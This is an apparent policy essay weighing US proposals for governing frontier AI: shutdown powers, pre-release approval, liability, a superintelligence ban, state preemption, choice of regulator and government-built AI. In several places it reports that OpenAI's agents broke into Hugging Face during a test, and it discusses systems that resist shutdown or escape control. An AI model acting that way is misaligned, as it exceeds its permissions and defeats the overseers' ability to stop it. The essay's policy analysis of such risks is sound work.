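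Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such a wait would address the months when a company is using a model that the public has not seen.

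Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wrote the AI Kill Switch Act to address a different problem, that a company might be unable to carry out an order to stop. The bill would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to use it. But it covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. The July attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would also exempt a new model until it had earned large revenues for a year.

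### Approval before release

Emergency powers require officials to show that a model is dangerous. An approval system puts the burden on the developer, who can't release a model until the government is satisfied. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a version of this in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test models for dangers including loss of control, scheming and use by foreign adversaries.

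Accounts of the bill differ on what a developer must do before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes safety criteria that a system must meet, while Biometric Update emphasizes that developers must take part in testing and supply materials. If taking part is enough, a developer could release a model that did badly in testing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards or licensing, so the senators left the design of a full licensing system for later.

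Their bill also has a gap. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an unapproved model for its own research.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker design, in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer can release it anyway if CAISI misses a deadline. How well this works would depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could finish two evaluations in the time allowed and developers submitted five models, three would be released without a completed evaluation. Removing the deadline would prevent that, but a shortage of federal testers could then delay harmless products for months.

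According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, released a roadmap in November that also calls for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, along with mandatory incident reporting and liability rules. The proposed authority covers deployment, while orders under the FRONTIER Act can also cover development and internal use.

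Officials who can block a model can use that power against companies they dislike. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act would require written findings, expiry dates and court review, and would send every order to Congress. Its process would also be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which might prevent another surprise export ban. Supporters of strong rules worry instead that a president who favors fast development will never use the power. An approval requirement protects the public better in that case, because a model stays off the market if officials do nothing.

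### Liability

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. A victim normally has to prove that the company was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, but under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act. Both would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A draft from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would combine developer liability with a federal evaluation program.

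Liability is attractive because nobody in government has to work out the right precaution. The developer knows its own systems best, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it should buy any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

This works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's assets. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an accident would cause harm H, the company has assets A, and a precaution lowers the chance of the accident by d. The precaution is worth d × H to society. But the company can't pay more than it has, so if A is smaller than H, the precaution is worth only d × A to the company.

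If a company has $50 billion and could cause a $1 trillion accident, cutting the chance of that accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth $5 billion to society but $250 million to the company. The company would refuse to spend $1 billion on the precaution, although society would gain five times that amount. The company may also become unable to raise money when it needs to pay victims. In November, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive's resignation, although no one was claiming damages for an accident.

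Congress could require developers to carry insurance, as it does for nuclear power plants, whose operators also pay into a shared fund after a large accident. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers. But they have little data on AI disasters, and they can run out of money, just as developers can. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed instead that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small accident shows that a developer had risked a much larger one. Courts would then punish the developer for that risk while it could still pay. However, the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, so an accident that cost $10 million would usually lead to less than $100 million in punitive damages.

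Liability is better suited to break-ins and other limited accidents than to the disasters that most worry supporters of the other bills, because no court could compensate anyone after human extinction. Liability could work alongside an audit law, since a published safety plan would help victims show that a company had broken its own rules.

### A pause and a ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Crowell & Moring says the bill would permanently bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

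In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", capable of operating beyond human control. The bill's criteria are more concrete and include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

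The ban's scope depends on whether a system must meet one of these criteria or all of them. If one is enough, the ban might cover products people use now, since existing models help write AI code and OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July. If a system must meet all of them, a developer might not know it had broken the ban until it had built a system it couldn't switch off.

The case for a ban rests partly on what developers have said. Amodei last year put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. Few governments would allow a power plant whose owner gave it similar odds of going badly. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told AP that building superintelligence was like playing Russian roulette. A group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier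 development. Its director argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

Amodei replied in his November outline that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. Casar answered that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned.

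Enforcing a pause within the United States would be hard but probably possible at first. Few companies have the large data centers, specialized chips and electricity needed to train a frontier model. Inspectors could watch the biggest sites, cloud companies could report large customers, and employees could report violations. Enforcement would get harder as training methods improved. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a run that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. Developers can also improve an existing model without a large new training run.

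Foreign governments are the harder problem, because American law could stop US companies and restrict chip exports but couldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from using the chips it already had. Sanders' bill would direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors can count chips from outside more easily than they can tell whether those chips are training a banned model or running an ordinary chatbot. A model's weights also fit on portable drives, so a laboratory could move a finished model without moving any machines. If the United States paused alone, it would give up much of its influence over a risk that would continue abroad.

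Other members want narrower prohibitions. Ro Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Under the bill, company employees could face criminal charges for deploying an unauthorized system or disabling its safeguards.

### Which developers should a law cover?

Lawmakers can base a law's coverage on computing power, a model's capabilities, or the developer's size. Biden's 2023 order used computing power. That threshold lets a company know its duties in advance, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as training gets more efficient.

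The FRONTIER Act handles changes to its computing threshold badly, because Commerce could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Officials would have to consider improvements in efficiency, but those improvements let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. Congress would have to pass another law to cover models that fall below the threshold. One defense of the restriction is that it stops officials from extending the law to small developers without a vote in Congress. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more flexible in one respect. It would let the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, though Congress would have to approve it.

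A trigger based on capability is closer to what people fear. Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), for example, has a trigger for models that show, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. But a developer can discover an ability only by testing for it, often after most of the training is over, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to test.

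A law that applies only to large companies spares students and small firms the burden. Revenue is a poor measure of size, because a laboratory can be well funded and have nothing to sell. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $3 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a company would have to report critical incidents but could avoid the safety plan and the audit. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's draft as covering companies that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, so it would include such a startup once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. A combination of measures works best, with computing power as an early signal, spending to exclude small firms, and dangerous abilities as the trigger for the strictest duties.

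### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Opponents of licensing argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. A compliance department that costs $10 million a year is trivial for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but takes a fifth of the revenue of one with $50 million. Delay can hurt a startup even more, because it has to pay its staff while it waits for permission. Suspicion is reasonable when large companies ask for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023. Some senators anticipated the problem in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), writing that new requirements should not "bar new entrants".

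Supporters can reply that frontier training already costs so much that paperwork is a small part of the barrier to entry, and that high thresholds exempt nearly everyone else. That is a good answer on cost but a less convincing one on who sets the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would base their safety plans partly on widely accepted industry practices, which today's leading developers largely wrote. A newcomer with an unusual but safer method might have trouble getting a verification organization to accept it.

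The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also counts an open-source release as deployment, and developers who release their models' weights complain that they might earn nothing from a model to pay for compliance. But once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them the way a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. That is a reason to test open models more carefully before release.

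### The dispute over state law

Preemption of state laws may be the hardest issue to settle. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a federal AI law that displaced state ones, and Trahan agreed after the announcement of Mythos, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Their June draft would have blocked state rules on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

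The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower. States could not impose new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the act is meant to preempt. Those laws already exist, and the clause forbids "new" obligations, so courts might have to decide whether they remain in force.

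Supporters of a single national law point out that a developer trains one model for the whole country. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in a 2025 draft statute that differing state rules on training and release especially burden startups and open-source developers. A large state such as California could also set policy for everyone, since no company wants to build a separate model for one state, and voters elsewhere have no say in California's laws.

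The patchwork of state laws is not yet very burdensome. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. States can also try out rules before Congress adopts them, and Congress has been slow. A federal ceiling would prevent states from responding to a new danger even if Congress then did nothing for years. An expiry date, like the one in the June draft, would limit that harm but give companies less certainty.

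A federal floor lets states go further, which is what Jacobs, Lieu and now Trahan want. It guarantees everyone some protection but doesn't solve the problem of differing state laws. As a compromise, Congress could preempt only the state duties it has replaced with equally strong federal ones. If the new law required annual audits, for instance, states could not require a second audit of the same plan but could still legislate on dangers the federal law left out.

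The choice affects whether a bill can pass. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Preemption is one of the few things Democrats can offer those Republicans, so a bill that only sets a floor could be better policy but less likely to become law. State governments can improve the odds by continuing to pass laws, because each new state law gives companies another reason to accept a federal one.

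## Which office should lead, and whether the government should build advanced AI itself

The sponsors of these bills disagree about who should hold the new powers. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Sanders and Casar want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have Commerce write the rules and the National Security Agency (NSA) examine the models.

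The choice of lead office matters because an agency's other duties affect what it does with bad news about AI. Intelligence officers are used to keeping secrets, the Commerce Department wants American products to sell, and White House staff work for a president who may not want to alarm voters or investors.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Independence from the president | Openness | Power over developers | Access to the president |
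|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, in the Commerce Department | High, but few staff | Low | Has published mainly on Chinese models since June | None | Little |
| OSTP | Few people who can test models | None | Moderate | None | High |
| Super Intelligence Force | Borrowed from agencies | None | Low | None of its own | Very high |
| NSA | High in cybersecurity | Low | Very low | None over the release of commercial models | Through defense and intelligence chiefs |
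| New regulator | Would have to hire | Depends on its design | Could be high | Whatever Congress grants | Usually little |

### Moving the testers closer to the White House

OSTP gained influence over AI in 2026 but no new legal power. It had led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan and was to oversee how agencies carried it out, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the change was needed because of coordination problems with Commerce, according to a Reuters item carried by CNA.

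Critics told the Associated Press, in a report carried by La Nación, that the White House might soften or bury the center's findings to please the technology industry. White House officials stopped the center's public assessments in June, which supports their concern. But the officials did so without moving anyone out of the Commerce Department, which shows that being there gave the center little protection.

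Kratsios's views are another reason for caution. In July 2025 he complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He thought the government had gone wrong by testing for existential risk, and wanted NIST to develop standards that companies could use for their own tests. A year later he told Congress that the testing center needed more resources. He may have changed his mind as models became more dangerous, but a program that depends on one adviser's opinion can easily shrink again.

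OSTP could also end up with conflicting jobs. *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025) describes Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, under which OSTP would set up a program for AI developers to seek waivers from federal regulations. The same small office would then help companies avoid rules while supervising the people who test their models.

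Supporters of the move answer that it would bring the center influence and money. The claim about influence is plausible. Kratsios is also an assistant to the president, and a former member of his staff told Statecraft that this rank matters because few people hold it. Testers who reported to him might have more than a peripheral role the next time officials consider blocking a model.

The claim about money is weaker, because Congress controls the center's funding and was already considering an increase. While the center was still run from Commerce, the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to establish it in law and provide $20 million a year, twice its present budget. FedScoop reports that Obernolte also offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need, but the committee's senior Democrat said she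 would have supported it.

An office can have access to the president without the president controlling what it publishes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the president's economic advisers the monthly jobs figures shortly before everyone else, but it publishes them on a schedule set in advance. CAISI could similarly publish a summary of each evaluation on a fixed date. This would make interference more visible but wouldn't prevent it. The bureau's schedule didn't stop Trump from firing its commissioner in August 2025, hours after it published weak figures.

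In October the White House also sought outside advice on AI risk, commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The council does not appear to have published the report by early December. David Sacks, who serves on the council, is to lead a risk study that seems to be the same project. Because he has criticized the most worried researchers, it will matter whether the council also heard from people who disagree with him.

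### The Super Intelligence Force and the security agencies

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal work on AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, who coordinates 18 intelligence organizations as Director of National Intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career in corporate law, financial regulation and national security, with no background in AI research. His three deputies are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defense and treasury secretaries are also members, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026).

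At its first meeting, on October 15, the Force set up three committees. Michael leads the one on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The White House formally established the Force for 120 days, which would end on February 12, 2027. In that time, the Force is to recommend what role the federal government should play.

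The Super Intelligence Force is led by the head of American intelligence and includes several cabinet members, so it can get agencies to cooperate in a way that CAISSI can't. Its agenda is also broader than the June order, which covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. But the Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing, but they would have to use laws written for fraud, hacking and other familiar offenses.

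The NSA has a stronger claim to technical skill, at least in cybersecurity. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the agency access to covered models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances and capacity to do this work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

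This division of labor has some appeal, because Commerce would write the rules in public while the NSA ran tests that have to stay secret. The reviews would check whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would not cover the risk of losing control of an AI system, which the NSA, as a codebreaking agency, has no special experience in judging.

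Secrecy can also make a security program less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that developers who hadn't been briefed on the unpublished review framework might not join because they didn't know what it involved. Hospitals and utilities also can't prepare for a weakness that nobody has told them about.

An intelligence agency may have its own reasons not to warn the public about what it finds. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so it could use the flaw for spying. Hackers obtained the agency's attack tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organizations had not installed it. If the NSA tested an AI model that was very good at finding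 such flaws, it would again have to choose between warning the public and keeping an advantage.

The security agencies are also customers. In June Trump told them to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He addressed the accompanying directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to 15 officials but not to the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. An agency in a hurry to use a model has some incentive to overlook the model's faults, but it also has a strong interest in knowing whether it works.

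Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's role partly addresses this concern, since the FTC protects consumers and the Force plans to consult civil liberties groups. But neither the FTC nor those groups can easily challenge a decision based on classified tests. An intelligence agency is also poorly placed to help someone harmed by a biased hiring system.

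In November the White House replaced Cairncross, who ran much of this work and had carried out the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Senators had raised his lack of cyber experience before confirming him. He had also clashed with colleagues and technology companies over how closely to oversee developers. If the plan to move CAISSI's officials survives, Davies will presumably take over Cairncross's half of it.

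On November 25 the White House announced that its cyber policy and operations teams would come under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. MeriTalk reports that the aim was to integrate the government's cybersecurity programs. The change could speed up decisions in an emergency, but it may make them harder to examine afterward. The Senate confirms the National Cyber Director, while most of the National Security Council's staff need no confirmation, and a federal appeals court has ruled that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the council's records.

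The White House also said that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. Together, these roughly 600 people would not replace the nearly 1,000 employees the agency had lost since January 2025.

### A civilian regulator, with nuclear power as a guide

A regulator created by Congress could have lasting legal power, which the Force lacks. Nuclear power is a useful comparison because the government first put promotion and safety in the same agency. Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged private nuclear power and licensed the reactors. Critics said its enthusiasm for the industry weakened its attention to safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, while another agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and development.

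The lesson applies to several of today's candidates. The Commerce Department promotes AI exports, and the Energy Department is building AI for scientific research. Either could run tests, but a separate body would be better placed to decide whether a model passed.

The table follows a model through a process like the one for reactors.

| Step for a reactor | Equivalent for AI | Where the comparison fails |
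|---|---|---|
| Permit before construction | Approval before a large training run | Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior from its design, but nobody can predict all of a model's abilities before training |
| License before operation | Approval before a company uses the model internally or releases it | Reactor designs change slowly, while developers may update a model every few weeks |
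| Federal inspectors based at the plant | Federal staff inside the company | They would need to follow software experiments as well as physical equipment |
| Order to shut down | Order to switch off the model | A reactor stays in one place, but people can copy a model's weights |

The inspectors are the easiest part to borrow. They could see how a company uses a model before release, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The permit before construction is the hardest to borrow, because a regulator would have to approve a training run without knowing what model it would produce, and so could judge the company's precautions but not the model.

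Nuclear power is also a warning about excessive caution. American utilities have finished very few reactors since the 1990s. High construction costs and cheap natural gas explain much of this, but critics also blame slow and expensive licensing. When a utility builds a coal plant instead of a reactor, the pollution kills people, but nobody blames the nuclear regulator for those deaths. An AI regulator would face the same temptation to prevent visible accidents, even if that meant losing benefits that nobody would know they had missed.

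A regulator's independence is hard to guarantee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners with staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. Trump still removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025, before Hanson's term ended. A new AI commission might therefore start with bipartisan membership and lose it within a year.

The Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose would have less formal independence, because a president can fire a cabinet secretary at any time. It would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and probably low enough to include GPT-4. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the secretary would adjust the figure every year.

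The pause in their bill would last until the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. This would give companies an unusual reason to want a working regulator, but the length of the pause would depend on federal hiring. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them with unqualified people.

Clayton may try something much lighter. He could let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such an organization for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority writes rules, inspects firms and can expel brokers from the business.

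That system works because the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, and lets the commission reject the organization's rules or reverse its penalties. An AI version without such a law would have no power over a company that left. It could still be useful for writing technical standards quickly, especially if Congress later gave a public agency the power to enforce them.

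Congress could also divide the duties among several offices. CAISI could run most tests and publish summaries, while the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories ran the classified ones. A White House office could coordinate emergency responses, and a regulator created by Congress could decide what developers must do. But an urgent finding could get stuck between offices, so the law would have to name one official who must act on it.

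### Committees, a caucus and a technology office

Congress has a similar problem with divided responsibility. Almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing bills on AI by late 2025, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). A single committee could build expertise and handle bills that now must go through several.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the December 1 contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. AP reported that, as of December 4, lawmakers had not decided whether to create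 a new Senate committee.

How a committee is set up matters more than what it is called. The House can create a select committee by itself, while a joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers. Select committees often can't send bills to the floor, and one without that power would threaten the existing chairs less but also achieve less.

Nuclear power offers a precedent here too. From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could write legislation as well as hold hearings. Its members became experts, and it was one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. But critics thought it had grown too close to the agency and industry it oversaw, and putting expertise in one committee lets lobbyists focus their effort there.

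For now the House has the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after an incident. It can't send a bill to the floor, and it can't issue subpoenas, so a company could decline to attend. It is still useful because members of both parties can learn about a problem together before they have to vote on it.

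A revived Office of Technology Assessment would give members of Congress advice that came from neither companies nor the White House. In 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million to restart the office, but the final law did not include the money. The original office's reports often took a year or more, which would be too slow for many questions about AI. A new version could write short briefings during an incident and reserve long studies for subjects such as liability. It would still need other people's test results, because a congressional office of that size could not run its own evaluations of frontier models.

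### Should the government build advanced AI itself?

The proposals so far assume that private companies will keep building advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. Despite the name, it suggested long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would mainly fund private development rather than replace it with a government laboratory.

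The closest the government has come to building advanced AI itself is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform for training scientific models and creating AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The mission is meant for research in fields such as energy and materials, not for building general AI, although the computers and staff it brings together would be useful for that too.

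A full program would be expensive. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of national output in its peak year. The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be $120 billion a year, or 12,000 times what Congress gives CAISI.

The safety argument for public ownership is that a government laboratory has no shareholders and doesn't need to release a product before a competitor does, so it could wait to release a model until its researchers understood it. It could also keep the weights on isolated computers and require security clearances. Having one project instead of several would also leave fewer places for something to go wrong. If five companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single project run with the same care.

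That calculation depends on the public project replacing the private ones. If the companies kept working, the government would be a sixth developer, and the chance of an accident would rise to 47 percent. The commission's plan would have let the companies continue and given them more money, so the safety argument gives the plan little support.

The record of government secrecy is mixed as well. Soviet spies penetrated the original Manhattan Project, and one, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The reactors that made the plutonium, at Hanford in Washington State, left contamination that the government is still cleaning up. Officials there had no shareholders to please, but they had a military deadline and little outside scrutiny. A program to beat China to general AI would have the same problems of deadline pressure and little scrutiny.

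A national project could also make China move faster. Supporters can answer that China will pursue advanced AI whatever Washington does. That may be right, but a declared crash program would give any Chinese official who wants one a stronger case. China might also try to disrupt the American project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the United States raced for a decisive advantage, a rival would probably respond with espionage or sabotage, possibly including attacks on data centers.

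Concentration of power is the more basic objection. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He was talking about control over the information people receive, and he thinks others exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. But his concern applies at least as strongly to a system that could also plan cyberattacks or do the work of thousands of officials. A president who wants to break the law today needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. If the government had sole control of such a system, the president would need fewer people.

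Private ownership doesn't remove this danger, since a few executives could hold similar power without having won an election. But competing companies limit one another, and the government can check them from outside. If the government owned the only laboratory, that check would have to come from courts, Congress and inspectors with access to classified work.

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the government should develop some AI of its own so that it doesn't depend on a handful of contractors. A modest public laboratory of this kind could stay somewhat behind the frontier and still train experts, build systems for public agencies, and repeat companies' safety experiments. It would speed up the race much less than a crash program, but it would also do little to make the companies' most advanced work safer.

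Others would have countries share ownership. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a secure international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This would address the race to build it and the risk that one country would dominate, but only if every capable country joined and the ban on outside work held.

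In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activity and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to inspections and to penalties it could not veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI laboratory shared between countries would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first, and a hidden copy of a model would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a plutonium plant.
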